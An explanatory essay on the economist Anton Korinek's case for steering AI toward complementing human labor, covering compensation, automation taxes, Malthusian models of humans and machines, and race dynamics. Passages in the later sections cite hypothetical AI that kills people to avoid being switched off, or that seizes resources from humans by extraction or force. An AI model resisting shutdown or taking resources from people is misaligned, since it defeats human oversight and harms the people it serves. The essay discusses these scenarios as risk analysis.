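# Anton Korinek's case for steering progress in artificial intelligence

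## The 2019 argument: why markets may steer AI in the wrong direction

Steering technological progress means influencing which innovations people develop, whether by persuasion, public research, government purchasing, taxes, subsidies or regulation. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek (2019) argued that market prices are a poor guide to which inventions society should want, and that AI makes them a worse one. He concluded that governments and innovators should steer AI toward raising the demand for human work and away from several other harms.

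Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, studied financial crises until 2015, when he turned to the economics of AI (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He is now on leave at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and leads research there on how AI could transform economic activity. A shorter version of the 2019 paper appeared under the same title as a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI (Korinek, 2020). The working paper also has sections on the professional biases of economists and ethicists, the ethics of redistribution, and market failures that AI could make worse.

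### Is it right to introduce technology that costs jobs?

Korinek begins by asking whether it is right to introduce a technology that puts people out of work, a question on which economists and ethicists tend to disagree. An economist's first answer is yes, because if a machine does the work more cheaply, the displaced workers can do something more useful elsewhere and the economy produces more from the same resources. An ethicist is at first inclined to say no, because people lose their livelihoods through no fault of their own.

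The economist's answer relies on markets that do not exist. Nobody can buy insurance against technology making their occupation obsolete, so workers bear the full loss. Jobs also provide company, status, and a sense of purpose and belonging. These have no market price, so a firm ignores them when it compares the cost of a machine with its wage bill. But the ethicist has to admit that prices carry information. Wages that rise in one trade and fall in another reflect what many people want and how scarce it is, and no committee could easily collect that knowledge. A general ban on job-destroying technology would discard this information. It would also have prevented most of the long-run gain in material living standards, which have risen more than tenfold in the advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. Machines that took over hard physical labor contributed much of that gain.

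Economists who trust the market to decide which technologies to develop often rely on the "invisible hand" theorem. According to the theorem, if markets are perfectly competitive, exist for everything people value, and have no side effects on outsiders, no reallocation of resources could make one person better off without making another worse off. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of technologies, so it covers only the allocation of existing steel, land and labor among known uses. Inventions change that set, and the theorem doesn't imply that the most profitable ones are the most valuable. Inventors also usually need some monopoly power to earn back their costs, which violates the theorem's condition of perfect competition.

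The lack of a theorem doesn't show that markets choose badly, and governments might choose worse. *Distorted Innovation* (2023), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, describes a common view among economists that the state should support basic research and otherwise let the market decide where research effort goes. A long record of failed attempts at "picking winners" supports this view. Acemoglu takes a middle position. He assumes that private firms are best placed to experiment, but argues that identifiable forces can push all of them off course in the same direction. One is pollution and similar side effects. Another is high markups, which draw research toward the products with the highest margins. A third is prestige: many AI researchers most covet advances that match human performance, which pulls effort toward automation and away from tools for workers. His estimates for industrial automation,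 health care and energy point to sizable distortions, though he calls the evidence suggestive. Korinek's premise therefore has some empirical support from outside his own paper, and it doesn't require officials to predict which inventions will succeed.

Korinek argues that economic value often prevails when it conflicts with ethical values, partly because it is easier to measure. A manager can read the profit from a decision off a spreadsheet, but harm to fairness or dignity has no agreed unit, and people tend to give more weight to what they can quantify. The other reason is competition. A firm that forgoes a profitable but unethical practice may lose business to one that doesn't, which can lead to a race to the bottom.

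### From lower wages to the compensation argument

The largest part of the case concerns inequality. Before the Industrial Revolution, better technology mostly didn't leave people better fed, because the population grew until it absorbed the extra output. Industrial machines then needed human operators, so labor became more productive and wages rose broadly. Korinek sees a different pattern in the four decades before 2019. In the United States, the poorer half of the population had almost no real income growth, while real incomes doubled for the top 1 percent, tripled for the top 0.1 percent and quadrupled for the top 0.01 percent. He attributes much of this to the automation of factory work and routine information processing, though he acknowledges in a footnote that tax policy, trade with low-wage countries, weaker unions and corporate market power also contributed. He doesn't estimate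 how much of the rise in inequality is due to technology, and a smaller share would weaken the case for steering.

An innovation changes which inputs firms want, and therefore what those inputs earn. Most people displaced by a machine keep looking for work, so the damage is mainly lower wages and secondarily unemployment. People with the skills to build or run the new system earn more. Owners of capital and land may gain or lose, and consumers usually gain. An innovation is labor-complementing if it raises the demand for human work and labor-replacing if it lowers it.

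An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it, and for which the decision-maker doesn't pay. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Economists call an externality pecuniary when it works through prices or wages, as when an invention lowers the pay of warehouse clerks. Pecuniary externalities can also be positive. Korinek thinks technological progress since the Industrial Revolution has probably been very good for humanity on net, but that low-skilled workers in recent decades are the exception.

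Many economists reject this argument because a pecuniary externality only redistributes income. If total income has risen, they reply, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and whether they do so is a political question. Korinek answers that the possibility of compensation settles the matter in only two cases.

In the first case, the government can use lump-sum transfers, which are idealized payments from winners to losers that change nobody's incentives. Suppose an AI system adds $12 million a year to the incomes of its owners and users and cuts clerks' wages by $10 million. With a lump-sum transfer, the government can move $10 million to the clerks and leave the winners $2 million better off. But actual taxes discourage the activity they fall on and encourage avoidance, and benefits can change what recipients do. If raising the $10 million shrinks output by $3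 million, only $9 million of the gain is left, so no policy can fully compensate the clerks and still leave the winners better off.

Economists still use the idealized case. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises the wages of workers it complements and lowers the wages of workers it substitutes for. A tax on the first group pays for a subsidy to the second, and everyone ends up better off. This works because each person in the model supplies the same amount of labor whatever the tax, so the transfer doesn't change firms' costs or their use of AI.

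Korinek's argument is in some tension with itself here, since he too relies on labor supply that responds little to wages when he explains why automation lowers pay. If people worked the same hours regardless of pay, a tax on wages would do little harm. But taxes and benefits affect more than hours. People also rearrange their income to avoid tax, and a subsidy to a shrinking occupation gives its members a reason to stay in it. Korinek grants that modest redistribution costs little, but holds that the cost rises more than in proportion to the amount redistributed. If so, compensation should work tolerably well for small disruptions and badly for large ones, where steering would have the most to offer.

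The second case is a society that cares only about total income, not about who receives it. Korinek calls this "strict utilitarianism" and notes that most utilitarian philosophers would reject it. Such a society would approve an innovation that took income from everyone but one person, as long as that person gained slightly more than the rest lost. Korinek instead proposes weighing the gains and losses that remain after any compensation, because he thinks a dollar lost by a minimum-wage worker probably matters more than a dollar gained by a billionaire. If a dollar lost by a clerk counts double, the uncompensated $10 million loss in the example counts as $20 million, which outweighs the $12 million gain.

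This is a good argument for considering distribution when evaluating a technology. It doesn't yet show that steering is better than compensation, because turning down a productive invention also means giving up output. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz later compared the two in a formal model.

Automation also doesn't always increase inequality. Korinek gives the example of radiologists, who earn so much that incomes might become more equal if AI displaced them. He describes two ways to judge this outcome and doesn't choose between them. Someone who considers only the resulting distribution could welcome it. Someone who starts from the status quo would object that the radiologists had lost their livelihoods to a decision in which they had no say, and Korinek finds it odd that the law punishes theft while society celebrates entrepreneurs who automate away other people's incomes.

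AI has not displaced radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five or at most ten years, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reported that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10 percent over the decade and that their average pay had reached $571,000. Reading images is only one of their tasks, cheaper imaging has helped raise demand for scans, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final read. AI could still harm well-paid workers more broadly. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which draws on a 2026 technical report by Korinek and colleagues, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in the scenarios where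 growth is faster than anything in economic history.

### Three routes for steering

Korinek suggests that society might forgo an innovation that raises output if it leaves many people worse off and nobody can realistically compensate them, though he doesn't propose to stop automation. Society might also develop some innovations that are not quite commercially viable but would benefit many people. He describes three ways to make these choices.

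One of Korinek's proposals is to make entrepreneurs and researchers more aware of how their work affects wages. As an example, he describes a project he was part of to develop "intelligent assistants" that would help unskilled workers do higher-value tasks and so raise the market value of their labor. He is confident that many such inventions would also be profitable. If so, firms may not have built them already because the research prestige that Acemoglu describes drew attention elsewhere. But where worker-friendly design costs money, awareness has to contend with the competitive pressure that Korinek blames for the triumph of economic value. At least one large developer is now considering this approach. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, said in September 2026 that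 his team was exploring whether Anthropic could direct its technology toward augmenting workers, and that he did not know if it was possible.

Governments could also steer technological progress. They fund a good deal of research and could direct more of it to technologies that raise the demand for labor. Because they are large employers and customers, their decisions about automation and the conditions they set for suppliers directly affect a substantial part of the labor market.

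The third is to tax innovations that replace workers and subsidize those that enhance their role. Korinek cautions that it is sometimes hard to judge an innovation's effect before anyone has developed it. Radiology suggests that this caveat deserves more weight than he gives it. An official who believed Hinton's forecast in 2016 would have taxed image-reading software as labor-replacing, but the profession went on to grow.

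Partly for this reason, the more practical version of the third route may be Korinek's complementary proposal to change the price of labor itself. He observes that labor is the most heavily taxed factor in the US economy, which gives firms an extra reason to use less of it. Shifting taxes elsewhere and expanding wage subsidies such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings, would weaken that incentive without anyone having to classify inventions. Work by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo supports his observation about taxes. They put the average US tax rate at 25 percent for labor over the last few decades and at 5 percent for capital such as equipment and software in the 2000s and 2010s, as Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management. According to Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, they believe this leads to too much automation of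 a kind that destroys jobs and barely improves efficiency.

US policy has since moved the other way. A 2025 tax law lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate on new corporate investment in equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and in prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. But the same analysts expect the law's expensing rules to raise business investment by only about 1.4 percent. This is a reason to doubt that modest tax changes, in either direction, would do much to change the course of AI.

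### Harms beyond the labor market

The rest of Korinek's case concerns profitable products that erode something people value but markets don't price. His first example is discrimination. If an AI system screens loan applicants using biased or unrepresentative data, its decisions are both unfair and inefficient, so economists and ethicists can agree on the remedy. The problem is harder when the data are accurate. If members of an ethnic group have defaulted more often in the past, a lender profits by charging them all more, which most people think is wrong. Deleting ethnicity from the data is not enough, because a system can infer it from other details. Programmers can impose a rule against discrimination, but the rule then has a visible cost in dollars, which tempts managers to relax it.

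Korinek uses the phrase "hacking the human brain" for algorithms that exploit simple drives to push people into choices that don't fulfill the purpose of those drives. His examples are personalized advertising, sensational links and videos that start by themselves, and he compares the result to a mild drug addiction. The same techniques can serve a person's long-term goals, as fitness apps do. Evidence that AI can change behavior has grown since 2019. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior as well as on attitudes. These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but not that commercial products work against their users' interests.

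People can lose autonomy even when a machine decides well. Many drivers want to make their own choices on the road even though an autonomous car might drive better, and imposing the better decision deprives them of something they value. Korinek also makes an economic argument about autonomy. Ownership gives people control, so if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, workers gradually lose their say over how society uses its resources, long before any machine is intelligent enough to seize control.

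For such problems, Korinek mentions a proposal that innovators assess a technology's social impact before investing heavily in it, much as builders assess environmental impact. He also wants regulation, but he expects it to lag behind the technology, so he thinks innovators bear a good deal of moral responsibility.

His last externality is a shortfall in demand. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work, and neither governments nor central banks can always make up the difference. Korinek only sketches this argument, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formalizes a version of it. In the model, N identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves a firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but each further task is harder to integrate, at a rate k. Each displaced worker also reduces spending in the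 industry by ℓ. The firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N of this spending, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, although the firms' combined profit would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. If AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and other income replaces 30 percent of lost pay, then s is 0.70 of the wage and ℓ is 0.35. In a market with very many firms, each firm then automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together.

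A tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the demand loss that the firm ignores, closes the gap. The size of the gap depends on how much spending disappears. If new jobs or transfers replaced all the lost pay, ℓ would be zero and no tax would be needed. Where the gap exists, the tax can be justified without an ethical judgment about how to weigh workers against owners, because the excess automation lowers profits too.

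## The long-run scenario: human labor without value and machines as economic agents

In the last part of the 2019 paper, Korinek considers a future in which human work has almost no market value. This could happen if people build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in general intelligence. He treats it as one possibility among several and mentions skeptics who think machines will never match human general intelligence.

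### When a machine costs less than keeping a person alive

Even if machines outperformed people at every task, employers would still hire people for some of the work if the machines were expensive or scarce. Human labor loses its value when machines also become cheap. Suppose a machine can do any day's work for $5, while a person needs $10 a day to stay alive. No employer has a reason to pay a person more than $5, so a full day's work no longer covers food and shelter. Korinek compares human workers in this situation to oxen, which farmers no longer use for plowing because an ox costs more to keep than its work is worth.

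People with enough land, shares or savings could live on the income from them. Everyone else would depend on redistribution. Without it, Korinek expects a return to the conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when hunger limited the population. This would still be a pecuniary externality, but one that threatens people's survival.

Korinek sees a central dilemma in ever more intelligent AI. The economy may come to depend on agents with no moral importance and no longer need the agents who matter morally. If economic value were the only guide, he writes, it would be logical to phase out humanity. But he strongly favors keeping humanity alive, so people would need an income that doesn't come from work.

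He thinks superintelligence could produce so much growth that providing this income would be comparatively easy. Although he argues earlier that large-scale redistribution is costly, a vast economy could keep everyone alive with a small share of its output, and taxes can't discourage people from working if nobody would pay them to work anyway. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, likewise find that harm to work incentives constrains tax policy less once AI displaces human labor. The harder problem is probably political, since people who lose their incomes also lose much of their influence. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, suggest that almost everyone in the world would oppose building AI that displaces all labor without first ensuring that humans have enough to live on. Even if they are right, countries could disagree about who should pay for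 people in places that own few of the machines.

Wages may never fall this far. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as a set of tasks, with machines gradually taking over the more complex ones. If enough very complex tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. Labor also keeps much of its value in the most disruptive near-term scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek helped write. In that scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, and the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that labor's share falls from about 60 percent to 45.2 percent. These figures imply that workers as a group would earn about as much as without the extra growth, and that owners of capital would receive nearly all the gain.

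### A model of humans and machines competing for land

The 2019 scenario is based on a model that Korinek presented in two talks the year before. Economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects that people invest in. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) describes both as absorbing resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and as supplying work. He calls the machines artificially intelligent agents. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explained in an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business.

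In the simplest version, humans and machines do the same kind of work on a fixed amount of land:

output = T^a × (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−a)

T is land, or any other resource in fixed supply. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that landowners receive as rent in a competitive market. Because this supply is fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the one before. A population is stable when each member absorbs exactly its subsistence level, which for a machine is the cost of maintaining and replacing it.

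Suppose a is 0.5, and land, human productivity and both subsistence levels are 1. Without machines, the stable human population is 1, which could stand for a billion people. Output is also 1, split equally between wages and rent.

The next case adds machines that are four times as productive as humans, and humans own all the land. Humans gain from more machines until the last one produces just enough to cover its upkeep. At that point humans and machines together do the work of 4 humans, and output is 2, which supports 4/3 humans and 2/3 machines. A machine does the work of four people and costs 1 to maintain, so one person's work is worth only 0.25. Land rent supplies the other 0.75 that each person needs.

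If machines own the land instead, they collect the rent and multiply until there are 4 of them. A human could then earn only 0.125 by working and would receive no rent, so the human population falls to zero. The same equations cover the case where each side owns half the land.

| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage | Rent per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, before machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
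| Humans | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Half each | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.125 | none |

The technology is identical in the last three rows, so ownership alone decides whether humans gain from the machines or disappear.

According to Korinek, even if humans own everything, machines help them only if (1−a)·Am/sm is greater than Ah/sh, where sm and sh are the subsistence levels of machines and humans. In the example, machine productivity has to exceed 2, because a less productive machine would use up more than it added. Beyond that point, better machines keep helping humans who own the land, even as the value of their labor disappears. At a machine productivity of 100, the wage would be 0.01, but the land would support about 25 times as many people as it did without machines.

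The model turns every gain into a larger population, which isn't what happened in rich countries after the Industrial Revolution. If the human population stayed at 1 in the second row, each person would have an income of 1.25 instead. The model also assumes that humans share the rent equally, which is a more important simplification. A person with no land and a wage of 0.25 would starve even if other humans owned all the land and every machine. The 2019 scenario can therefore occur even if machines own nothing, as long as most people live on their wages.

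Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, mentions several ways machines could still gain control of resources. They might accumulate wealth because they are more productive or more patient than humans, use superior intelligence to extract it from humans, or take it by force. He also suggests that technology corporations may be an early form of artificially intelligent agents, since they absorb growing amounts of resources while their shareholders have little control.

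The economy would not need human customers either. When machines own the land, they produce goods for other machines, and Korinek calls it a fallacy that humans are necessary to provide demand. Lost sales partly restrain firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but they would not do so in an economy where machines buy the output.

Korinek also considers a more general version with many goods, in which machines keep becoming more productive. He finds that the human population shrinks toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

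- Humans keep all the property rights, so machines receive only their upkeep.
- The fixed resources that people need to produce their own consumption goods have no value to machines.
- Human labor is essential for producing something that machines can't do without.

Superintelligence would probably leave people with only their property rights. If machines can do every task, they don't depend on human labor. They are also likely to compete with people for things people need, such as farmland, which can also hold solar panels and data centers.

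In the second talk, Korinek listed three policies. Governments could pay everyone a regular subsistence income, which technology might make cheaper to provide. They could set up a "human reservation" by giving humans restricted property rights, perhaps to land that its owners can't sell. Or they could steer technological progress. An income or a reservation would directly secure people a share of the scarce resources. Steering would have to either preserve some essential role for human work or favor machines that don't need the resources people live on. Preserving such a role becomes harder as machines become more capable, so steering looks like the least dependable of the three policies.

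### Does machine welfare count?

Korinek says only that the economically important agents may not be morally relevant. He doesn't claim that machines will have welfare, meaning that their lives could go well or badly for them. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, he leaves open whether people should, or will have to, attribute moral agency to machines. Moral agency is different from welfare. Korinek and Balwit explain that a moral agent is accountable for its actions. A newborn baby's suffering matters even though the baby is not accountable for anything.

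The 2018 model doesn't depend on machine welfare either. Korinek calls machines agents because of how they behave, and he notes that absorbing resources requires no consciousness. He sometimes describes a machine as maximizing utility, but treats this as mathematically equivalent to maximizing its growth. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), he starts from monism, the view that mind and matter are not two separate substances, and describes the human brain as a supercomputer. This allows for machines with experiences but doesn't imply that any machine will have them.

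If machines did have welfare that counted, the economically important agents would also matter morally, and an economy without humans would have some value. If every life at subsistence level is worth living and society should maximize total welfare, the ranking of outcomes depends on what fraction of a human each machine counts for. If that fraction is 0.4, the example's outcome with 4 machines and no humans is as good as the one with 4/3 humans and 2/3 machines, and dividing the land equally is better than either. If a machine counts as much as a human, the machine-only economy has the highest total welfare.

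Most people would probably reject adding up welfare if the result favored their own extinction, and they could do so without denying that machines matter. Korinek's argument from the status quo would still apply, but the arrangement that protects humans in the model would be harder to defend. Korinek interprets that arrangement as meaning either that humans own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". If machines had welfare, the first would resemble slavery and the second would be poverty. Taxing machines to support humans would also take something from beings whose interests counted. Developers might avoid these conflicts by building only machines without welfare, if they could identify them.

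Korinek's later work doesn't resolve whether the welfare of machines should count. Korinek and Balwit distinguish AI that serves its operator's goals from AI that serves society's. They discuss ways to add up the welfare of all members of society, but don't ask whether a machine could be a member, and they close by referring to the welfare of humans. Their method could include machines, though it might then recommend different policies. Korinek and Lockwood consider a stage at which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. They treat taxing these systems as an optimal harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, and the best tax rate depends on how much humans discount the future. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) discusses the questions of alignment and control that AI's growing autonomy raises, but doesn't discuss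 machine welfare separately.

### The race to superintelligence

Superintelligent machines might also have goals that conflict with human goals, and would be better than humans at achieving their goals. Korinek uses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system programmed to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone to use the iron in their bodies, or to stop them from switching it off. Korinek himself argues why people might build such a system despite the danger.

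A researcher with a real chance of creating the most powerful AI ever built could gain fame, power and wealth. She would also suffer in a catastrophe, but most of the loss would fall on other people, and she may be overconfident about her ability to control the system. She may therefore accept a risk that is too high for humanity. If 100 teams each took an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 9.5 percent. The risk to other people is an externality that doesn't work through prices, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction afterward.

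Competition makes the problem worse. If the first team to succeed gains a lasting advantage, every team has a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Militaries may join the race for strategic reasons, and secrecy would make it harder for the public to object. Korinek concludes that no single company or research team should determine how superintelligence develops. He calls for a large public effort that involves all of society's stakeholders, but he doesn't say who would lead it, how it would bind militaries or foreign competitors, or whether it should slow the work down.

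In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar argument about competition in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

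Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, where Korinek now works, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on using AI to build better AI. These proposals are much more specific than Korinek's, but they mainly concern the speed and safety of development, while Korinek also wanted the public to help decide its direction. The two approaches overlap, since Amodei argues that slower progress would give society more time to deliberate.

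Amodei has more confidence in competition than Korinek does. He believes that companies can create a "race to the top", in which rivals copy safer practices because job candidates and customers reward them, and he compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But he also says that commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is very real, and his company's commitments suggest how strong it is. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such a gap would follow from Korinek's argument, because a company that waits alone risks falling behind.

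Some critics think even the proposed law would be too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to make time for negotiations.

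## From argument to model: what Korinek and Stiglitz found, 2020 to 2026

The 2019 paper left open whether society should steer technology or let it develop freely and compensate the losers. Korinek took up this question with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, in a paper they revised over six years. In their April 2020 draft, *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) set out the basic model and left the best mix of steering and redistribution to future research. That August, they added models of automation and of workers' bargaining power. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) develop these further, though their section on economies with many goods is unfinished. The versions of May 2025 and March 2026 add the conclusion that steering does little good if human labor loses most of its value.

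### Steering when transfers are costly

In the model, people own labor, capital or both, and firms choose among technologies. Korinek and Stiglitz compare the market outcome with what a social planner would choose, meaning an imagined decision-maker who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. If the planner can make lump-sum transfers, she picks the technology that produces the most and divides the output as she likes. Competitive firms pick the same technology, so she has no reason to steer. If she can't make transfers, people have to live on what they earn, so she gives up some output for a technology that pays poorer people better.

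This case for steering is narrower than the one Korinek made in 2019. Markets in the basic model maximize output, so only a concern for distribution can justify interfering with them. *Inefficient Automation* (2022) groups the model with others in which the government sacrifices efficiency for equity. It objects that this literature ignores how hard it is for displaced workers to move to new jobs.

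The 2021 draft applies the model to automation. Production consists of many tasks, of which capital does a share A and workers do the rest:

output = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

K and L are the amounts of capital and labor. Owners of capital receive a share A of output, and workers receive the rest. Suppose K and L are both 0.5, and welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1 percent raise adds as much to a rich person's welfare as to a poor person's. The planner gives workers a weight of 0.8 and owners a weight of 0.2.

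| Policy | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steering only | 34.5% | 0.952 | 0.624 | 0.329 |
| Steering, plus transfers that lose 20% | 44.5% | 0.994 | 0.724 | 0.226 |
| Free transfers | 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Steering alone gives workers about 72 cents for each dollar that owners lose. Cutting automation from 50 to 45 percent lowers output by only 0.5 percent and raises workers' income to 0.547, but further cuts lower output by more. Even a planner who cared only about workers couldn't raise their income above about 0.66 by steering, while free transfers give them 0.8. Economists call a tool like steering second-best because it is worth using only when a better one isn't available.

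Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) allow transfers, but at a rising cost, as Korinek had argued in 2019. The planner steers until any further steering would lose as much output as it saves in tax-system waste. In the table's simpler case, where transfers always lose 20 cents on the dollar, she steers only a little, and transfers provide about three quarters of the workers' gain.

To make firms choose the planner's technology, a government could tax or subsidize it. The 2021 draft derives the right rate, which the 2025 version writes more compactly:

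τ = −Σ (∂w_h/∂A) × Cov(u′, ℓ_h)

The sum runs over the factors of production h, such as unskilled labor, skilled labor and capital. The term ∂w_h/∂A is the effect of technology A on what a unit of factor h earns, u′ is the value of an extra dollar to a person, and ℓ_h is how much of the factor that person owns. The covariance is positive if the factor's main owners are the people who most need another dollar. τ is negative, meaning a subsidy, if the technology raises those people's earnings, and positive, meaning a tax, if it mainly raises the return on capital that rich people own. In the "steering only" case, automating one more percentage point of tasks would add about 0.006 to output, so a tax of that size per percentage point keeps firms from automating further.

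The 2025 version extends the formula to many goods by including prices. For example, an innovation that makes food cheaper can be worth subsidizing even if it doesn't raise wages, because poor households spend much of their income on food.

The 2025 version also considers a tax on robots that are perfect substitutes for workers. Without the tax, no worker can earn more than a robot costs. Suppose output is √(K × (L+R)), with one unit each of capital (K) and labor (L), and robots (R) cost 0.25 each. Firms use 3 robots and pay a wage of 0.25. A tax of 0.10 per robot raises the wage to 0.35 and cuts the number of robots to about 1. If workers also receive the revenue, they gain 0.20 in total, and owners of capital lose 0.29.

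Costinot and Werning (2019) found that technological progress is always welcome if the government can tax labor income and the firms that the new technology affects, even when it has no perfect way to compensate the losers. This weakens Korinek's earlier suggestion that society might forgo an innovation.

All these taxes face the forecasting problem Korinek raised in 2019. The 2021 draft suggests that governments could instead promise to act once an innovation's effects are clear. A government that took this approach would not have taxed radiology software on the basis of Hinton's forecast. But the promise could influence developers only if they believed a future government would keep it.

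### Why more productive workers can earn less

Korinek's 2019 example of a labor-friendly innovation was the intelligent assistant, which makes unskilled workers more productive. In their joint paper, Korinek and Stiglitz show that higher productivity doesn't always raise pay. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 1/2, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital reduces the ratio of labor to capital by about 5 percent. Economists call two inputs gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

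With an elasticity of 1/2 and one unit each of capital and labor, the model becomes:

output = 1 / (1/a_K + 1/a_L)

Here a_K and a_L are the productivities of capital and labor, and both start at 1. The last two rows of the table show what happens if investors then add or withdraw capital until its return is back at 0.25.

| Change | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
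| Labor twice as productive | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Capital twice as productive | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Labor twice as productive, capital adjusts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Capital twice as productive, capital adjusts | 0.646 | 0.418 | 0.25 |

When labor's productivity doubles, each worker does the work of two, but the number of machines stays the same. Capital becomes the scarce input, and its owners collect more than the entire gain in output. Korinek and Stiglitz divide the effect on the wage into two parts. If everyone's income had grown in line with output, the wage would have risen from 0.25 to 0.333. The shift of income from labor to capital then lowers it by 0.111, to 0.222. Doubling capital's productivity has the opposite effect and makes labor scarce.

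The April 2020 draft assumed that capital and labor are gross substitutes and listed intelligent assistants among the innovations that raise wages. By August, Korinek and Stiglitz considered gross complements the more plausible case. In that case, a planner who wants higher wages should make capital, rather than labor, more productive. They had also first cited ride-sharing platforms, which help drivers find passengers faster, as an example of technology that increases demand for labor, but in August they used them to illustrate how higher productivity can lower drivers' pay.

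But the 2021 abstract still names intelligent assistants as labor-friendly. So do Korinek's undated memo, *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. The example may still be right, because wages fall under narrower conditions than the 2021 draft implies. The draft puts the cutoff at an elasticity of 1, which is correct for wages relative to the return on capital. Wages themselves fall only if the elasticity is below capital's share of income. If that share is 40 percent and the elasticity is 0.7, a 10 percent rise in labor's productivity raises wages by about 4 percent and the return on capital by about 9 percent.

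The drafts also hold the amount of capital fixed. Once capital adjusts, making labor more productive is better for workers in the example than making capital more productive. The example also has only one kind of labor, so it can't capture Korinek's original hope of helping unskilled workers do jobs that used to require training. A navigation system may raise the pay of people who couldn't otherwise work as drivers, even as it lowers the pay of taxi drivers who know the city. An intelligent assistant can therefore be good for workers, but nobody can tell from its design alone whether it will be. Critics have since gone further and argued that no technology is inherently good for workers.

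In slides for a January 2022 conference, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) consider a similar choice in public research, where a fixed number of scientists can work on either general efficiency or automation. In their model, research on general efficiency always raises unskilled wages, while research on automation lowers them if machines can replace unskilled workers easily enough.

### Bargaining power and the quality of jobs

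Firms may also choose technology partly to weaken their workers' bargaining position. In the 2021 draft, a firm decides how specialized its jobs should be. Specialization raises productivity, but workers who can't be replaced can demand higher pay. The firm therefore chooses less specialization than would be most productive. The more weight a planner gives to workers, the further she raises specialization above the firm's choice. The draft's examples of technology that makes workers easier to replace are conveyor belts and standardized fast-food procedures. In this model, steering can raise both productivity and pay, which it can't do in the automation example.

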